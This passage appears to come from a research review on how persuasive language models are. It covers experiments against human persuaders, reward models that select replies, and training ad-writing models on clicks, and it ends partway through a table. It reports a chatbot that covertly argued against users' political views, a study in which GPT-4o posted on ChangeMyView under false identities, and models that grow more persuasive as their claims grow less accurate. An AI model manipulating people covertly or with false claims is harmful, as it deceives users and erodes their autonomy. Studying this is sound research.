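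Errors don't cancel when most of them go in the same direction. The digital twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about ten real people. Familiar questions may be easier because the training data contain many polls about them. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A newly written message is more like those less familiar questions.

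Errors that are the same with and without a message also cancel, so GPT-4 could forecast average effects well in the *Nature* study even if it would have simulated individuals badly. But an average effect is not always enough. If people sign a petition only when their support is above 70, half of the divided audience would sign and none of the simulated people would. An average also cannot show that a message wins over half of an audience while annoying the other half.

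Ranking writers relies on averages too. Suppose people are more persuaded by writer A than by writer B in 70% of comparisons, and a simulated listener is right 57% of the time, with random mistakes. It will prefer A in

0.57 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.30 = 53%

of comparisons. A's lead looks tiny, but with a few thousand comparisons the test will still almost certainly rank A first. So a listener that is barely better than chance on single messages can be good enough to rank writers.

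This works only if the mistakes are random. If credentials sway the simulated listener more than they sway people, and B cites them in every message, B may win, and more comparisons will only make the wrong result look more certain. The models in Chen and colleagues' study shared many of their mistakes, which suggests that at least some of those mistakes are not random. The best way to find out how much such mistakes matter is to have people and simulated listeners rank the same set of persuaders. Han and colleagues' human study used only one persuader, so it can't show whether people would rank the ten models on Ψ-Bench in the same order.

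## How persuasive are the messages and conversations that models produce?

A single message from a language model persuades people about as well as a message from another person. In text conversations, models from 2025 and 2026 are more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Those experiments paid people to read or chat, but covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use had a much smaller effect. All of these studies questioned people directly or recorded what they did, so their results don't rely on a simulated listener or a judge like PersuasionBench's Oracle.

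### Single messages

An early experiment by Anthropic in 2024 used 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as online content moderation, with one claim for each side. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer, and several Claude models wrote arguments from four prompts. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class, and only the best, Claude 3 Opus, roughly matched the human writers.

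The experiment's weak control matters less when comparing human and model arguments, because readers of both rated the claims twice. However, the human writers had no particular expertise in persuasion, so matching them is a modest achievement.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve direct comparisons of models with human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. The pooled difference between their average persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g) in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

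A difference of 0.02 is tiny. If outcomes follow a bell curve, someone who heard from a model would end up more persuaded than someone who heard from a human in 50.6% of random pairs. Even at the top of the interval, the figure would be 52.6%.

The twelve results behind this average vary a lot. About 76% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so models probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so later models may do better. The charity posts that Caffier and colleagues had GPT-4.5 write raised slightly more money than the students' posts did.

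Seven of the comparisons involved single messages and five involved conversations. When the researchers accounted for model, format and subject together, models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages. This finding is tentative because the analysis estimated six numbers from only twelve results and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

Human and model messages can both be persuasive even when the difference between their effects is close to zero. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved agreement with a political position by 6.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and one by GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9.

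Two of the twelve comparisons measured perceived persuasiveness rather than attitude change. Persuasive-Pairs, a 2025 dataset that pairs short texts with versions rewritten by models, also measures perceived persuasiveness. People judged which text in each pair used more persuasive language.

PersuasionBench's writing test has models rewrite one tweet at a time, so the human experiments most like it are those on single messages. Those experiments suggest that models up to early 2025 wrote about as persuasively as ordinary people. The evidence that models are more persuasive than people comes mostly from conversations, which PersuasionBench doesn't test.

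### Conversations about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasive conversations, covering 19 models, 707 political issues and more than 42,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers told each model to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values.

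Across all the conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points. The table shows some of the strongest models in the study.

| Model | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version in a direct comparison. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model between the two. The researchers estimate that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive than its March 2025 version.

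Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than that general instruction. Training for persuasion helped some models, while giving models information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

Conversations were also more persuasive than single messages. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than its written message did, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

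Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their experiments may have been too small to detect a difference of about three points.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive conditions in the *Science* study also tended to be the least accurate. A model with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims from the conversations as accurate. On a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

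Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training in the study. It would be 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. In these conditions, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

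It is less clear whether the false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to provide facts. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims help. In Anthropic's experiment, the most persuasive of the four prompts was the one that allowed models to invent facts and sources.

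A later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI with expert human persuaders, found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners also seemed unable to tell them apart, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A model that produces claims quickly could therefore persuade people whether or not anyone has checked the claims.

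### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Campaigns already use videos to persuade voters, so a real campaign video is another useful benchmark for a chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made this comparison as part of two experiments with 19,145 participants. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state tuition at American state colleges. A conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video.

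The second topic was a higher minimum wage. The chatbots argued against it and raised the share of people who opposed it by 13.6 percentage points. A technical fault made the video for this topic appear as a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate the video's effect at 5.9 points.

The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote over 600 words. The results suggest that a campaign could persuade more people with a chatbot than with a short video, provided those people are willing to talk to it. But the results don't show that models write better arguments than campaign staff, because the chatbots had more time to persuade people than the videos did.

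Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The instruction to provide facts had worked best in the *Science* study but gave no overall advantage here. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, and the small gains for the other three models in the first experiment were within the margin of error. The instructions that work best for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

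Firm opinions are harder to change. Smithsonian magazine reported on an experiment in which American voters chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris bot moved almost four points in her favour, and Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump bot moved just over two points in his. The effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland.

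### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, which comparisons with ordinary writers or a short video can't show. Their four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Listeners weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

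Three of the experiments measured agreement with ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved agreement than a neutral chat did.

| Persuader | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
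| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The tournament started with 1,154 online workers and narrowed them down over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000.

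Even the best individual persuaders don't seem to have been more persuasive than the AI. The researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, and the highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, because nobody held enough conversations for a precise result. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

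The debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims. They were slightly more persuasive than before, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

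### The tie at human speed and length

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI that had to roughly match the debaters' message length and response time.

Slowing the AI down removed its lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Listeners rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker than the unrestricted AI's and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by only about half as much. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

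The tie suggests that the AI was ahead mainly because it could write more, not because each sentence was more persuasive. But the restriction changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The word limit may also have made the AI's messages worse in other ways.

Even with these restrictions, the AI did as well as elite debaters who had trained for weeks, and about twice as well as ordinary online workers. People are unlikely to impose such limits in text conversations, but the limits might matter more in speech, because listeners can't take in 300 words in a second.

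Some of the rules may have slowed the human persuaders down more than usual. The website blocked copying and pasting to keep them from using AI-generated text, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in a prepared answer. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so the results may not apply to a canvasser on a doorstep or a doctor writing to a patient.

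### Donations and signatures

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and Claude raised 21.3 pence more.

The AI's effect was therefore more than three times as large as the canvassers', though the paper's first version reported nearly three times. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain, with a confidence interval from 11 to 18 pence. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small decision, and persuading people to donate monthly from their own income may be much harder.

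In this experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked well in their petition experiments. In the petition experiments, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it, so a conversation can get people to act without changing their minds.

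In September 2026, the researchers contacted the listeners from all four experiments again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the listeners from the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

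A lasting effect makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the lasting effect was small, and most of the same-day attitude change that these experiments measure fades within months.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these conversations, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other common features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it before the experiment began.

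The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it can come up naturally in conversations about work, money or AI. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

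Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Covert persuasion would shift a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, and the open conversation would shift it by 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The same models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate experiment, one open conversation on the topic moved people's attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

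One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the website, but 40% of the group still never saw the chatbot mention basic income. Overall, the chatbot raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations.

But limited exposure accounts for a factor of only about two in the tenfold difference. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who actually received the arguments at 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The weaker effect of each exposure accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

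In the covert conversations, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as people with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. Among people with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the covert arguments was 0.14. If the open conversation kept about 40% of its effect after a month, as in the *Science* study, its effect would also be about 0.14. That is about twice the overall estimate for people who received the covert arguments, so the tenfold difference may shrink considerably over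 time.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with these restrained arguments, participants were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. People who think a chatbot is biased may also be harder to persuade, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

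The experiment covered a single topic, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company that trained its model to persuade, or controlled which sources it cited, might have more success. But the effect might be smaller in ordinary use, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and most political topics come up less often than work and money.

### Do laboratory effects carry over into ordinary life?

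Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran such experiments, partly agree. They note that their AI was most persuasive in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which would be hard to achieve without paying people. But they still regard AI that can outperform experts as a serious concern, because whoever has access to it could gain influence.

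Much of the disagreement comes from combining two quantities. The average effect on a population is

share of people who have the conversation × average effect on those people

Laboratory experiments measure how much a conversation with a model changes people's votes, but nearly all participants assigned a conversation have one, which may not be true of voters in general. If an open conversation moves votes by 21 percentage points but only one voter in fifty has one, the overall shift is about 0.4 points. The shift could be smaller if the people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot already have firm views. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote, according to figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

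The effect on people who take part in a conversation shows how well a model can persuade, but predicting whether AI will change an election also requires knowing how many people will take part. A model can therefore be very good at generative persuasion and still have a small overall effect on voters if few of them talk to it.

Reaching people also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with standard campaign methods, including the cost of getting voters' attention. It estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI and $100 for traditional methods, as Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The AI is very cheap to run, but the total saving is only about a quarter to a half. Simon, who studies AI's effects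 on society at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and defines persuasion broadly to include building relationships, attracting attention and influencing large audiences. An AI could be worse than a professional at these and still be better in a 14-minute text conversation, so the estimate doesn't contradict the experiments.

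Some evidence from outside the laboratory points the other way. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post replies on ChangeMyView. The model's accounts reached about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. In an earlier test by OpenAI, paid raters had put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile.

The researchers abandoned the ChangeMyView study after a backlash. Its accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim, so the two tests didn't measure quite the same ability. But nobody paid the users to read the replies, which suggests that a model can be highly persuasive outside a survey when people already want to discuss the subject. A chatbot that has to bring a political argument into a conversation about holiday plans lacks that advantage.

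## Does improving one ability improve the other?

Better prediction can improve writing if the predictions are used, for example, to choose the best of several drafts. But a model that learns to predict well can still write less persuasively than a model that predicts badly. There is very little evidence on whether practice at writing improves prediction.

### Training a small model on tweets

Singh and colleagues trained Vicuna-1.5-13B, the weakest writer in their tournament, on instructions made from 3 million company tweets, and compared three mixes of training data. In the simplest mix, the model practised predicting how many likes a tweet would get and writing a tweet to match a given number of likes. A larger mix added pairs of similar tweets, and the model also practised picking the stronger tweet and rewriting the weaker one into the stronger. In the last mix, 30,000 of the training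 examples included Vicuna's own explanations of why the stronger tweet had done better.

The table shows average accuracy over the three test sets and average tournament ratings. Vicuna and GPT-4o had examples in their prompts.

| Model | Better tweet | Right band | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-13B before training | 50.6% | 35.0% | 877 |
| Trained on single tweets | 77.2% | 59.8% | 1195 |
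| Trained on single tweets and pairs | 78.8% | 59.5% | 1293 |
| Trained on single tweets, pairs and explanations | 77.8% | 59.2% | 1299 |
| Smaller 7B model, trained on single tweets and pairs | 68.5% | 55.8% | 1099 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 44.4% | 1251 |

All three mixes greatly improved both abilities. This doesn't show that one ability improved the other, because every mix included practice at both.

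Adding the pairs to the mix raised the model's rating by 98 points, enough to win 64% of contests against the version without them, but raised its prediction accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. So a model's writing score can improve a lot while its prediction score hardly changes. Prediction may have had little room to improve, though, since even the Oracle predicted only slightly better.

The explanations made little difference to either score. The main text of *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* describes the model trained on them as consistently better, but the appendix reports no significant effect on the core tasks. When the models rewrote each tweet three times, the model trained on explanations was rated 17 points lower. The explanations seemed to help on other tasks, such as predicting votes on captions, where accuracy without examples rose from 53%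 to 60%. Vicuna was told which tweet had won before it explained why, and it couldn't have picked the winner itself, so many of its explanations were probably plausible stories rather than the real causes.

### A better predictor that writes worse

The model trained on single tweets picked the better tweet 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. But its rewrites were rated lower, at 1195 compared with 1251 for GPT-4o, which means GPT-4o would win 58% of their contests. GPT-4o was ahead on eleven of the twelve writing tasks, including writing from keywords, a web page or an image description, which are the kinds of writing the other model was trained to do.

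The reversal is stronger in the smaller 7B model, which also predicted better than GPT-4o but wrote only about as well as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o would beat it at writing 71% of the time.

One likely reason is that the tournament doesn't require a model to use its predictions. The model writes a tweet and submits it without comparing it with other versions. GPT-4o may write better first drafts because it is a much more capable model in general.

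Some of what the trained model learned may also be useless for rewriting, such as which products or dates go with more likes.

Nobody posted GPT-4o's tweets, so the reversal shows only that the Oracle scored them higher than the trained model's. If the Oracle gives higher scores to models that resemble it, that should have helped the trained model, not GPT-4o. But the Oracle might also overrate a polished style that GPT-4o uses, in which case real followers might not prefer GPT-4o's tweets.

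The 98-point gain from adding pairs is harder to trust. The Oracle had similar training, so training on pairs may have taught the model to write text that the Oracle scores highly.

### Choosing among drafts

A predictor can improve writing without writing anything itself. Suppose a model writes n drafts of a message, and their true effects have an average of μ (mu) and a standard deviation of σ (sigma). A predictor scores the drafts, and its scores have a correlation of ρ with the true effects. Sending a random draft has an expected effect of μ. Sending the draft with the highest score has an expected effect of

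μ + ρσe_n

so the gain from choosing is ρσe_n. Here e_n is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The formula assumes that scores and effects are jointly normal. If the scores are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of n scores will be e_n on average. A draft with a score of s has an expected effect of μ + ρσs, because a high score partly reflects a good draft and partly the predictor's error. Replacing s with e_n gives the formula.

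For example, take a predictor with a correlation of 0.3, which would pick the better of two random drafts about 60% of the time. If the drafts' effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the model writes ten drafts, the expected gain is

0.3 × 1 × 1.54 = 0.46 points

A perfect predictor would gain 1.54 points. The next table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Correlation ρ | Spread σ, in points | Drafts n | Expected gain, in points |
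|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 0.75 |

Doubling either the correlation or the spread doubles the gain. Writing more drafts helps much less. Doubling the gain that way would take more than 500 drafts instead of ten. If the drafts are almost equally persuasive, even a perfect predictor can gain little. With a spread of 0.2 points and ten drafts, it would gain only 0.31 points.

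So we can't tell from prediction accuracy alone how much a predictor will improve a writer's messages. We also need to know how much the writer's drafts differ in their effects. The correlation has to be measured across drafts of the same message, so GPT-4's 0.85 across many different survey experiments would be far too high to use here.

The formula also shows why the predictor that chooses a draft shouldn't be used to judge the result. Suppose the predictor's scores have the same spread as the true effects. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the predictor will score the chosen draft 1.54 points above average, but the draft will really be only 0.46 points better than average. A benchmark that used the same model to choose and to judge would report more than three times the real gain.

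### A reward model that picks replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this kind of choice on people in their *Science* study of political conversations. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of the conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. Researchers call a model that scores text this way a reward model. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies in one experiment and 20 in another, and the reward model picked the one to send.

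Picking replies made two open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 gained much less, with a weighted average of 0.63 points across two experiments. The change was −0.08 in one, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.80 in the other.

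Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more consistent, which left the reward model less to choose from. In the formula, this is a smaller σ. Dividing each gain by e_n gives a rough comparison:

Llama models, 12 replies: 2.32 / 1.63 = 1.42

Commercial models, 20 replies: 0.80 / 1.87 = 0.43

So ρσ was about three times as large for the Llama models as for the commercial models. A conversation involves several choices, so neither figure is a good estimate of ρσ for a single reply, but the ratio is still informative. It doesn't show whether the commercial models' replies varied less or the reward model ranked them less accurately. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because one of the Llama models has 405 billion parameters and the commercial group included GPT-3.5, which is probably much smaller.

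The reward model might have helped more if it had chosen among replies written with different persuasion strategies. In the experiments, all the candidate replies at a given turn came from the same prompt, which limited their variety.

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that some of those conversations may have gone well because the listener was easy to persuade, so copying them wouldn't help with anyone else. On PersuasionBench, training on successful tweets seemed to improve writing a great deal, but that improvement was measured with the Oracle, while the Llama result was measured with people.

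This experiment gives the clearest evidence here that prediction can make messages more persuasive, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to conversations with or without the reward model and measured the participants' own attitudes. But the models that wrote the replies didn't become better writers, since they were more persuasive only while the reward model was choosing their replies.

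### Advertisements trained on clicks

Researchers can also use a predictor to train the writing model to produce better first drafts. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a Meta tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They started with about 7 million pairs of advertisements written by people, where the two in each pair differed only in their main text. They trained a reward model on these pairs to predict which advertisement had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

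They then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama 2 model, producing AdLlama. The Llama model wrote advertisements, the reward model scored them, and training made the Llama model more likely to write text that scored highly.

The reward model picked the better advertisement only about 57% of the time, the same accuracy that GPT-4o had on PersuasionBench's tweets when given no examples. Yet in a ten-week randomised test with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those who had an earlier model trained to imitate good advertisements (about 3.3% compared with 3.1%). The 6.7% estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 13%.

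A predictor that is right 57% of the time can be more useful than it sounds, partly because clicks are noisy. Jiang and colleagues included advertisements with as few as 2,000 views. If two advertisements with true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% each get 2,000 views, the better one will have the higher measured rate only about 64% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would therefore score about 64% on pairs like this. PersuasionBench leaves out pairs with similar numbers of likes, so a score of 57% there probably reflects worse prediction than 57% on Meta's data.

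Better text may not be the only reason for AdLlama's success. Advertisers who had access to it created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, though not more advertisements. Facebook tends to show the versions that perform best, so having more versions to choose from could have raised the click-through rate even if the average version was no better.

The test also can't show whether AdLlama writes better than people, because it compared AdLlama with another model. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a more informative target, which is beating the click-through rate of the human-written text for the same product. Neither target measures sales. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred purchases, but these were too rare to give a reliable signal.

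During training, the reward model's scores kept rising even after the text began to get repetitive or irrelevant, so a rising score from that model is poor evidence that the writing is still improving. To decide when to stop training, the researchers used a second reward model trained on different data, along with some human ratings. They also added a penalty for length because AdLlama tended to write longer and longer advertisements.

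Training a writer towards high scores can also make its drafts more alike, which would leave a predictor fewer distinct drafts to choose from later. *RELATE* (2026), another method for writing advertisements, tries to prevent this by rewarding variety as well as predicted sales and quality.

### Training against a simulated listener

Collecting millions of clicks or thousands of conversations is expensive, so some researchers train the writer on a simulated listener instead. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to persuade the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The listener rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7, and the writer's reward depended on how much that rating rose.

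Cheng and You then tested the persuader on 475 claims, with the original listener and two others. The table shows the average rise in support before and after training with PPO, one of two training algorithms they tried. Both gave broadly similar results.

| Listener | One message, before | One message, after | Three rounds, before | Three rounds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, used in training | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
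| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training helped with all three simulated listeners, so the persuader didn't just learn a trick that works on one of them. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. A single message from the untrained persuader raised Mistral's support by 1.21 points, while one from the trained persuader raised Llama's by only 0.03. Language models also share many mistakes about what persuades people, so messages that work on several simulated listeners may not work on humans.

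Cheng and You's human study did not confirm the gains, because the participants didn't read anything the trained model wrote. The 45 participants read 149 conversations in which the persuader was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They judged whether the listener had changed its rating in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount, and in general they thought it had. The study also didn't measure whether the participants themselves were persuaded.

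This experiment could have tested whether learning to persuade also improves prediction, but Cheng and You measured only persuasion. The closest evidence is from PersuasionBench, where practice with pairs of tweets raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. That small gain may not have come from learning to write, because the model also practised predicting with the same pairs.

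## Why can the two abilities come apart?

A model can write persuasive messages without knowing which of them is best, because a writing score averages the persuasiveness of its messages, while a prediction score depends on ranking messages correctly. This follows from how the scores are calculated. Experiments also show that competent messages with the same aim often differ only slightly in persuasiveness, and that these differences are hard to predict. Models may also write persuasively by imitating persuasive text, using strategies that work on almost anyone, or adjusting to people's replies. These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have directly tested whether they cause the gap. Some of the gap in PersuasionBench is an artefact of scoring, so these explanations need to account only for the remainder.

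### An average and a ranking

Suppose appeals by human writers raise support for a policy by 3 points on average. A model writes four drafts that each raise support by 4 to 5 points, then ranks them.

| Draft | True effect, in points | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1st |
| B | 4.3 | 4th |
| C | 4.7 | 3rd |
| D | 5.0 | 2nd |

The model's drafts average 4.5 points, so it writes much better than the humans. But it ranks the weakest draft, A, above all the others, so it puts only three of the six pairs in the right order, which is no better than guessing. Even if it sends draft A, it beats the human average by a point.

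V(π) is the average of the drafts' effects, τ, while accuracy depends only on the differences between those effects. Adding 10 points to every draft's effect would raise V(π) by 10 and leave accuracy at 50%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, made this comparison on tasks such as maths problems and trivia questions. Each model wrote several answers to the same question and then chose one as the best. The researchers compared the chosen answers with answers picked at random, so the difference in quality is the gain from choosing, ρσe_n in the earlier formula. They found no statistically significant gain in 54 of 56 tests. LLaMA-3-70B, for example, solved 77.7% of the maths problems with a random answer and 78.8% with its chosen answer.

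A gain near zero can mean that the model judges poorly (low ρ) or that its answers are about equally good (low σ), and the experiment doesn't separate the two. None of the tasks involved persuasion, and the newest models date from early 2024.

The toy case is also of limited use in explaining PersuasionBench, because it describes a model ranking its own similar drafts. PersuasionBench uses tweets that companies wrote and whose likes differ by at least 40 percentiles. A model that reliably writes 4-point messages must avoid writing 1-point messages, so we might expect it to recognise one. Failing to do so is consistent with the arithmetic in the toy case, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why a model would fail.

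### How much competent messages differ

The best evidence on the size of these differences comes from political advertising. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns tested 617 of their own video advertisements on more than 500,000 participants. The data include every eligible experiment from one testing company, so campaigns couldn't hide disappointing results. Participants watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

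Measured effects vary partly by chance. The researchers estimated how much of the variation was random error and removed it to get the standard deviation of the true effects.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice, in points | Standard deviation of true effects | Standard deviation within an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
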